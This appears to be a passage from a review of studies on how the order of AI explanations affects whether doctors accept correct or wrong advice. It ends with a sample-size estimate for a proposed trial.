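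The other candidate studies have different limitations. The study of blood products compared a clinical explanation with SHAP scores, but the two differed in wording and content as well as order, and the study's main result was about acceptance. Chu and colleagues varied the layout, but the doctors in their study were nearly always right. Jabbour and colleagues included wrong advice and a group without explanations, but their explanations were marks on an image, which had no order to vary.

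A proper test could use the two-order method of Bergus and colleagues to compare clinical order with order of importance. It would have to include some wrong advice, and the researchers would need to report separately how often doctors accepted correct and wrong advice.

Such a trial would have to be fairly large. If doctors accepted 40% of wrong advice with one order and 30% with the other, researchers would need about 350 judgments of wrong advice for each order to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each doctor saw 20 cases and the AI was wrong in five, that would take at least 70 doctors per group, and probably more, because judgments by the same doctor tend to be similar. Spitzer's experiment had about 25 radiologists per group.
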